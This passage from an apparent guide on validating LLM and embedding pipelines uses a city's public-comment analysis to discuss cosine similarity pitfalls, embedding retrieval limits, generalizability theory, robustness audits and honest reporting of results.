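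Suppose a model gives two films the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a user the embedding (1, 2). It predicts that the user's interest is 5 in the first film and 1 in the second, and the films' cosine similarity is (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8. If we divide the first number in each film's embedding by 3 and multiply the user's first number by 3, the films become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the user becomes (3, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the films' similarity is now 0. Both versions do equally well under one common training objective, so we can't learn anything about the films from either similarity. Under another objective the solution is unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best measure of similarity.

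They expect similar or worse problems in deep models, the kind used to embed text, but do not prove it. Bouhsine (2026) responds in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the ambiguity disappears if a suitable training objective keeps every embedding at length 1. One minus the cosine is then half the squared distance between two embeddings, so cosine and distance rank texts identically. Since nearly all leading text-retrieval models use embeddings of length 1, the 2024 proof is a weak reason to distrust them. However, a well-defined score can still measure something other than what the city cares about.

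Embedding methods have difficulty separating opposite statements, such as "The city should keep street parking" and "The city should not keep street parking", which share a topic and nearly all their words. Developers typically train text embedding models to place related texts close together, and contradictory sentences can be closely related. Marín argues that this training rewards shared vocabulary, subject and sentence structure, whether or not the content is true. For example, a made-up answer about a US retirement account can reverse the tax rules and still be embedded close to the correct answer, because both use the same financial terms.

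The human-written answers in the table above fit this argument, since they were much closer to the correct answers than HaluEval's were and harder to tell apart from them. On TruthfulQA, whose false answers reflect common misconceptions, a truthful answer was closer to its question than a false one only about 36.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Style may explain part of this, because the truthful answers were longer and more hedged. These tests are only indirect evidence about negation, since they compare true and false answers instead of a sentence and its opposite. The city could test its own model directly by writing the opposite of each policy statement and checking whether each restatement is closer to the original or the opposite.

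*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out that when each text has a single embedding, a high similarity score may show that two texts are related overall but miss a detail in one passage. For example, the score for a long letter about parking may not reflect a legal objection on page seven.

### Similarity to a reference answer

Researchers also use cosine similarity to score an LLM's output against a reference answer. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) tested this practice on configuration files that tell an online service how to build and test software. Sixteen LLMs wrote 53,808 files from descriptions in the official documentation of four services, and Ghaleb compared each file with the documentation's own example. A file could score low because it missed a step, invented a setting or misread the task, or simply because it was shorter than the reference, even though it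 was correct.

A correct answer could also score badly for being longer than the reference. In one case the reference was a single line, "permissions: {}". GPT-4o reproduced it and scored near 1, while two other models put the same setting in a complete, well-formed file and scored near 0. Ghaleb examined 86 tasks on which the models' scores differed widely. In 59 percent of them, the main cause was that some models wrote a fragment and others a whole file. A broken answer was the main cause in only 21 percent.

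High similarity did not guarantee a usable file either. On GitHub Actions, one of the four services, GPT-4o had the highest average similarity of all the models, but only 17.2 percent of its files satisfied the service's formal rules, compared with 94.8 percent for GPT-4.1. The rules are also an imperfect standard, because they require a complete file and the prompt had asked for a minimal one, so a fragment could break the rules and still be what the user wanted. People who judged 385 of the files from all the services by hand found 41.3 percent usable with at most trivial edits.

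Training a 32-billion-parameter model to match the references raised its average cosine similarity from 0.627 to 0.779 but lowered the share of files that satisfied the rules from 81.0 to 56.7 percent, because the model had learned to write fragments like those in the documentation. A team that chose between the two versions by cosine similarity alone would pick the one whose files are less likely to work on their own.

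Ghaleb used only one embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A different one might change the scores but probably wouldn't solve the problem. Seven other similarity measures, most of which don't use embeddings, ranked the LLMs in much the same order, and all of them compare the output with the same reference.

### Checks that use several embedding models

In *CheckEmbed*, Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) ran the same check of LLM output with six embedding models. The check collects several answers from an LLM to the same question, embeds each whole answer and measures how similar the answers are. The answers should vary more when the LLM lacks the relevant knowledge. On 238 generated biographies, the check's scores correlated with human ratings of accuracy at 0.67 to 0.74, depending on the embedding model. The check was therefore informative but far from perfect with all six models.

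That agreement is a correlation, so it doesn't mean that the same thresholds will work for every embedding model. Besta and colleagues suggest that an answer is very likely good if the average similarity is above about 0.9 and the standard deviation is below about 0.05. Their own example of an answer the LLM was sure of would narrowly fail, with a standard deviation of 0.06. A team that uses a different embedding model should set its own thresholds.

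The kind of error seems to matter more than the embedding model. In Marín's results, switching among the four models changed the success rate by at most 9 points on either set of questions. Moving from HaluEval to the human-written answers lowered it by 19 to 26 points with every model. One person wrote all 212 of those answers, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Besta and colleagues also found that results depended on the material. One planted factual mistake was enough to make the scores clearly different for scientific descriptions, but summaries of legal articles needed more than five.

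This check cannot detect an error that the LLM repeats every time, whichever embedding model it uses. The models that kept making the same wrong moves in Checkers Jumping would look consistent, and therefore reliable.

### Embedding models and LLMs on the same tasks

The city could also drop embeddings and ask an LLM to choose the policy statement. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten LLMs with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The table shows scores out of 100 for the best overall LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best embedding model for each type of task.

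| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.2 | 90.8 (SFR-2) |
| Grouping texts by topic | 66.6 | 66.7 (SFR-2) |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 88.5 | 88.8 (Qwen3-E-4B) |
| Deciding whether two texts match | 83.2 | 87.1 (KaLM-12B) |
| Finding relevant documents | 64.5 | 56.0 (Octen-8B) |
| Overall | 77.6 | 77.2 (Octen-8B) |

The overall difference is well within chance, but one pass through the tasks cost $154 with Gemini and 11 cents with Octen-8B. Some test conditions favoured the embedding models. They could use labelled examples for classification, while the LLM had none. For deciding whether two texts match, the researchers chose each embedding model's threshold using the test data, so those scores only partly reflect the difficulty of setting a threshold in a working pipeline. The retrieval tasks favoured the LLM, which could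 read the whole collection at once because none had more than 415 documents.

An embedding model that does well on one type of task won't necessarily do well on another. SFR-2 came first in classification and grouping but scored only 77.9 at rating sentence similarity, almost 11 points behind the best model. Rating similarity is probably closer to what the comment pipeline does, so a city that picked SFR-2 for its classification score might get worse results than it expected.

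The two approaches can also be combined, with an embedding model drawing up a shortlist and an LLM reordering it. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning, this raised a strong embedding model's score from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, where the searches are more ordinary, the best combination scored 60.3, lower than the 63.1 of the embedding model alone. The city would have to test which benchmark its comments resemble.

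### A proved limit on single embeddings

Most of the failures so far depend on a particular model or threshold. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit that applies to every model of a certain kind. The model gives each document and each query one embedding of length 1, with *d* dimensions, and ranks documents by cosine similarity. The proof assumes that for any set of *k* documents out of *n*, some query must return exactly that set, and that the documents in the set must all outscore the rest by at least 2γ. Then

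*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets.

Any two different sets of the same size each contain a document that the other lacks. The queries for these sets must rank those two documents in opposite orders, each by a gap of 2γ, so the query embeddings are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query embeddings therefore don't overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. That ball has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of each smaller ball, so there are at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ sets.

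The formal proofs about classifiers described earlier each covered one trained model. This proof does not depend on the training data, the language or the software, so if it shows that a failure must occur in one model with 1,024 dimensions, the same failure must occur in every other 1,024-dimension model that meets its assumptions. More training cannot prevent the failure. A system can avoid it only by breaking an assumption, for example by using more dimensions, accepting a smaller gap or giving each document several embeddings.

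The comment pipeline is far from the limit. The formula requires at least three dimensions to return any pair of the forty statements with a gap of 0.2, and embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands. To return any ten documents out of a million, it requires at least 52. The requirement grows with the size of the set. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, shows that in a large collection the gap can't exceed about 1/√*k* for sets of *k* documents, however many dimensions there are. For sets of 100 documents the maximum is about 0.1, so no single-embedding model can return every such set with a gap of 0.2. But few users need every possible set. The city's lawyers want one particular set of about 100 comments, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

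Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct answers in their top 100 results. The researchers' own results suggest that the theorem does not explain this failure. In a version with only 46 descriptions, 12 dimensions were enough when they fitted the embeddings directly to the answers, yet real models with up to 4,096 dimensions still failed. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for queries with *k* correct answers if any gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers is acceptable. For LIMIT, that is five dimensions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler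 and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the widest possible gap needs a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

The difficulty seems to be learning where to place the queries. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated the best possible embedding for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these query embeddings found at least 95 percent of the relevant documents, while query embeddings from trained models rarely found more than half. After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the correct documents for new ones. A model that keeps several embeddings per text found 99.8 percent.

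The single-embedding models that researchers have tried score poorly on LIMIT, so it is reasonable to suspect that the next one will too. But unlike the failures that the theorem proves unavoidable, these scores might still improve with a better training method.

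## Judging how far a result transfers

Suppose the city's pipeline now agrees with its coders on 88 percent of comments, and a neighbouring city wants to copy the approach with its own LLM, prompt and embedding model. The neighbour needs an estimate of how much agreement to expect and how far off that estimate might be. The first city can produce both by testing several configurations and measuring how much their scores differ.

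### Configurations as a sample

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for problems of this kind. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people, whose scores depend partly on which examiner and questions they get. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to ratings by LLMs. The analyst treats each tested configuration as a sample from all the configurations the claim is meant to cover, then splits the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) by source.

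Suppose the choice of LLM contributes a variance of 36 squared percentage points, the prompt 9, the embedding model 16 and everything else 20. Suppose also that these effects add up, so that a good prompt helps every LLM equally. The total variance is then 81, so the result from one randomly chosen configuration has a standard error of √81, or 9 points, as an estimate of the average over all configurations.

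Testing every combination of several LLMs, prompts and embedding models reduces the error, because each variance is divided by the number of options tried:

standard error = √(36/*n*ₘ + 9/*n*ₚ + 16/*n*ₑ + 20/(*n*ₘ*n*ₚ*n*ₑ))

Here *n*ₘ, *n*ₚ and *n*ₑ are the numbers of LLMs, prompts and embedding models.

| LLMs | Prompts | Embedding models | Configurations to run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
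| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.0 points |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 50 | 3 | 600 | 3.8 points |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 | 3.4 points |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the error less than using twice as many LLMs, and costs five times as much. With four LLMs and three embedding models, the error cannot fall below about 3.8 points, however many prompts are used. The 60 scores all come from the same four LLMs, so a team that treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of about 1 point, a quarter of the true figure.

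If the 60 configurations average 80 percent agreement, the neighbour's best guess for its own pipeline is 80 percent, not 88. Results vary by 9 points around the true average, which is uncertain by 4.1 points, giving a combined uncertainty of √(81 + 16.5), or 9.9 points. The neighbour should expect anything from about 61 to 99 percent, with a 31 percent chance of reaching 85. Further testing by the first city would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the neighbour's own choices.

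### Which configurations count

The neighbour might do better than 80 percent if it tunes its pipeline as carefully as the first city did. The estimate applies only to configurations like those in the sample, so the city has to decide whether to sample plain configurations or tuned ones. Kishore stresses that choosing which prompts count is a substantive decision. A rewording that adds a new criterion creates a different test, and near-identical rewordings hide how much wording affects the result.

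Researchers differ on which prompt changes to treat as samples from the same set. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as samples from a wider set of common strategies. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends analysing a switch to step-by-step reasoning separately, because it may change how the program reads the answers or even what the test measures. Sampling across strategies suits a claim about what happens under any common prompting strategy, but if the claim is only about the wording of one prompt, it is better to sample rewordings of that prompt.

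The city must also decide whether its claim covers other LLMs. Suppose it tests one LLM with each combination of five prompts and three embedding models. Under the variances above, the average of the 15 scores has a standard error of 2.9 points if the claim covers only that LLM, and 6.7 points if it covers LLMs in general. Messing usually prefers the narrower claim, because people choose their models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to all LLMs. The narrower claim would suit the first city but be of little use to the neighbour.

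LLMs fit the theory imperfectly. Four models give a poor estimate of how much models vary. In Kishore's example with three models, the 95 percent interval for this variance is 0.020 to 4.136. The available models are also not a random sample, and nobody can sample next year's models yet. The method can therefore estimate transfer to a similar existing LLM much better than transfer to a future one.

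### When the effects don't simply add up

The illustration left out interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, persona format changed cooperation by 76 points in one model and 1 point in another. Interactions matter most to users who care about individual texts, such as the city's lawyers.

Kishore measures interactions in simulated data, in which three LLMs rate 120 requests by language learners for politeness and fit. Each LLM uses four prompts and rates every request five times per prompt. The five runs of a single configuration agree almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.93. A generalizability coefficient measures how far a configuration's scores reflect real differences between the requests:

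*G* = variance between requests / (variance between requests + variance from error that reorders them)

*G* is only 0.74 for one run of one configuration. The largest source of error is that the LLMs disagree about which requests are better. Running one configuration five times raises *G* to 0.78, while spreading four runs over two LLMs and two prompts raises it to 0.88.

Studies of real LLMs also find large disagreements between models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven LLMs scored the same call transcripts on several qualities. Only 34.4 percent of the variance came from differences between the calls. Another 33.4 percent came from some LLMs scoring everything higher than others, and the remaining 32.2 percent came mostly from disagreement about particular calls. For "integrity" scores, differences between the calls accounted for just 13 percent. It is easy to correct for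 an LLM that scores everything higher by a constant amount, but somebody has to read the texts to resolve disagreements about particular ones.

The main source of error depends on the task. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three LLM judges rated 141 answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the overall result, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80 percent. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the main source before spending the rest of the budget. On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only a further 5 percent.

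A high *G* doesn't mean the scores are correct. Kishore gave the simulated LLMs a preference for longer requests, which raised *G* because every configuration shared it. Agreement with the simulated human raters also looked good. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between LLM and human scores with the length of each request.

### Generalizing to more questions

The coded comments are a sample too. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Evaluators often report the two as one. If a pipeline gives the same output on every run and matches the coders on 425 of 500 comments, its benchmark accuracy is 85 percent, with no uncertainty.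 As an estimate of its accuracy on all similar comments, the same 85 percent has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple model of this kind, the probability *p* of a correct answer depends on the LLM's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

An LLM with an ability of 1.5 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.5 and a 50 percent chance for one of difficulty 1.5. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats question difficulties as random draws from a population and each LLM's ability as a fixed number to estimate.

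The researchers applied the method to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of LLMs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who uses a leaderboard to predict performance on new questions may therefore see a difference that the evidence doesn't support. The mixed models gave estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but required extra assumptions.

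They also separated variation between repeated runs of the same question from variation between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of LLMs averaged roughly 83 percent. On word problems about small tables, the LLMs tended to be consistent when a question was repeated but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance differed less between questions. Running each question more times is therefore more useful for the fallacies task, while adding questions is more useful for the tables task.

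Generalized accuracy extends a result to more questions of the same kind, but not to a new prompt, a new embedding model or a different kind of comment.

### The robustness audit

Statistical methods estimate how much a number varies, but a conclusion can hold even when the number changes. If the share of comments opposing the parking removal ranges from 58 to 66 percent across configurations, "most comments oppose it" is true in all of them. Ye and colleagues' audit of social simulations tests whether a stated claim still holds under reasonable changes of configuration.

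The TRAILS taxonomy lists 13 kinds of change. Eight alter the simulation's design at three levels: the agents (such as their memory), their interactions (such as who sees whose posts) and the whole system (such as population size). The other five alter only how the same design is presented to the LLM, such as the order of equivalent instructions.

An accompanying audit card has five steps. Researchers state the claim, decide which changes matter to it, register the changes they will test and what would count as preserving the claim, report the results, and define the claim's scope. A change matters to the claim if it represents a real difference in the thing under study. In the simulated social network, connecting more like-minded people is such a change and may reasonably affect whether an echo chamber forms. Rewriting a persona from prose into a list should not affect the result.

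The distinction determines how to interpret a failure, as these invented results for the claim "most comments oppose removing the parking" illustrate.

| Verdict | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Robust | Opposition is between 58 and 66 percent in every test |
| Scope-limited | Opposition is 64 percent in web comments and 45 percent in letters |
| Implementation-sensitive | Opposition is 61 percent when the prompt is a list and 47 percent when it is a paragraph |
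| Inconclusive | Opposition varies between 44 and 58 percent from run to run, and there were only three runs |

The city can still use a scope-limited claim if it adds "in web comments", but it can't use an implementation-sensitive claim to say what residents wrote, because the answer depends on the layout of the prompt. A researcher with an awkward result will be tempted to present an implementation-sensitive claim as scope-limited, for example by claiming that it "holds for agents with prose personas". Registering the classification before the test makes that harder.

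The main practical objection is that a full audit would be too large. With three options for each of the 13 kinds of change, testing every combination would require about 1.6 million configurations. Ye and colleagues reply that stronger claims need more thorough audits. An exploratory simulation needs only a modest check that its result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model, while a claim about a social mechanism needs more testing and policy advice needs the most. Researchers can concentrate on the changes most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left untested.

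This reply considerably reduces the number of simulations needed. Changing one thing at a time takes 27 configurations, or 810 simulations at 30 runs each, although it will miss interactions. The reply is less convincing on how to choose the tests, since the paper also argues that nobody can know which changes matter without an audit. In the same team's October follow-up, two settings that had seemed harmless in gpt-5.2 had clear effects in other models. A small pilot across several models is a safer guide for choosing tests than intuition.

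### When a failure or a success is likely to carry over

The best reason to expect a failure elsewhere is that its known cause is also present there. The proved limit on single embeddings, for example, applies to every model that meets its assumptions. A known mechanism is weaker evidence than a proof but is often enough. The instruction to give one position per comment will cause the same failure in any LLM that obeys it. Successes also transfer when their causes are present. If agreement rose because a new prompt let the LLM keep both positions, the neighbour can expect a similar gain as long as its residents write two-sided comments about as often.

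When the cause of a result is unknown, the next best evidence that it transfers is repetition across model families, but testing only a few families leaves wide uncertainty. If four randomly chosen families all fail, as many as 53 percent of all families could still succeed, at 95 percent confidence. If ten fail, up to 26 percent could still succeed. The same limits apply with success and failure swapped. Families trained on overlapping data may also share faults, which weakens the evidence.

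A failure is more likely to carry over if the testers worked hard to prevent it with good prompts, tools and settings. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do. A success, by contrast, is more likely to carry over if it took little effort. If a plain prompt works at the first attempt on new comments, the neighbour will probably manage it too, but if the prompt took a month of tuning on one LLM, the neighbour may also need a month.

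Results from earlier releases also help. Queen and Zou found that many failures of ability disappeared in newer models, so a failure seen in a single release may not last. One that has barely improved over several releases is more likely to persist. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes such a case, based on tests of 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of reliability, which combined consistency between runs, robustness to rewording and the ability to predict failures, improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and the newest of those models are about a year old. A success is also more likely to last if it has already held through several updates without a new prompt.

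### What others need to know

The neighbour can judge these conditions only if the first city publishes enough detail. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026), a paper at the language-processing conference ACL, checked 55 papers on LLM pipelines from 2022 to 2025 for eight details needed to repeat the evaluation. Of these papers, 75 percent omitted the seeds, sampling method or number of runs, and 61 percent omitted records of the intermediate steps. They reported the prompts used to generate the output more often than the prompts used to evaluate it.

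The researchers then tried to reconstruct the full set-up of 20 of these papers from the text and appendices alone, and reported success with two. That count may be too high, because their own breakdown lists none of the 20 as fully specifying the model, the generation prompt or the sampling settings, all of which their rule for success required. But they ignored code repositories, which may have contained some of the missing details. They also didn't rerun any of the evaluations.

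For the comment pipeline, the restatements would be the most useful intermediate record. With the 500 comments, their restatements and the coders' matches, the neighbour could try its own embedding model without calling an LLM, and find out how much of any difference comes from the embedding step.

Official guidance on reporting is still provisional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark and analysing and reporting the results, and one of its practices is to qualify the claims. The Princeton researchers supported that practice and asked NIST to add that a single run can't establish reliable capability. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates showed no final version. By then the responsible office, now NIST's *Center for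 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, had issued another draft, on how much AI adds to what people can do. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until February 2027.

The international network, whose guidance builds on AI 800-2, asks evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt, why they made it and how it affected the result. The neighbour could then see whether 88 percent was the first score or the best of thirty.

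Evaluators can make that clearer still by registering their plan in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in which evaluators register their goals, evaluation design and project plan before they begin, and must document and justify any later change to the plan. The city would register its pass mark, its scoring rule, the number of configurations it intends to try and the comments it has set aside for the final test. Readers could then tell whether a result came from a planned test or was picked because it happened to be good, though registration wouldn't make the pipeline transfer any better.

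### Scores with an expiry date

Even a well-documented score goes out of date. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) propose reporting every score with the strength of its evidence, its scope (the task, language, type of model and date) and how long it is valid. They suggest that ratings by crowd-workers should be valid for weeks, controlled human studies for months and mathematical proofs indefinitely. They would treat an expired score as uncertain, not disproved.

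They also assign each kind of evidence a maximum reliability, from 0.70 for LLM judges to 1.00 for proofs. The 0.70 is poorly supported because it rests partly on a finding that models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers only 25 to 39 percent of the time. That finding doesn't measure how accurately an LLM judges someone else's text. The paper doesn't test how quickly scores go out of date, so the suggested periods are also guesses.

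Some parts of a result can go out of date sooner than others. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, uses questions chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9 and 74.6 percent. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public list scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6 percent. The questions were no longer of medium difficulty for the best models, but they still ranked models correctly. The paper therefore gives the date to which its claim about difficulty applies.

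Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that teams might rerun an old test just to renew its date, and reply that a rerun wouldn't raise the limit on its reliability. A larger problem is that a result's age is only a rough guide to whether it still applies. If the city stores an open-weight LLM and never changes its configuration, its result for the 5,000 comments will be as good in five years as it is now, but if it relies on a vendor's LLM, an update could make the result out of date tomorrow. The city should therefore follow Sargent's rule and retest after any change to the pipeline, and also set a date for retesting in case it misses a change.

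### Two ways to report the same result

Suppose the city's press office writes:

> Our validation proves that AI understands what residents want. It is 88 percent accurate and ready for use in any public consultation.

The test covered comments, not residents, and measured agreement with three coders. It used one configuration on one consultation. The city's analysts could defend this version:

> In October 2026, our pipeline chose the same policy statement as most of our coders for 88 percent of 500 comments on the bus lane (95 percent interval: 85 to 91). We drew the comments at random and had not used them to tune the pipeline. The result applies to English comments on this consultation and to one configuration, which we publish in full with the restatements. The pipeline is good enough to count how many comments support each of our forty statements. We did not test whether it can find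 legal objections, and the comments may not represent residents who did not write to us. We also tested 60 less carefully tuned configurations, whose agreement with most coders averaged 80 percent, with a typical spread of 9 points. Other cities should therefore test their own pipelines on comments that people have coded. We will repeat our test before the next consultation and whenever the LLM, the prompt or the embedding model changes.
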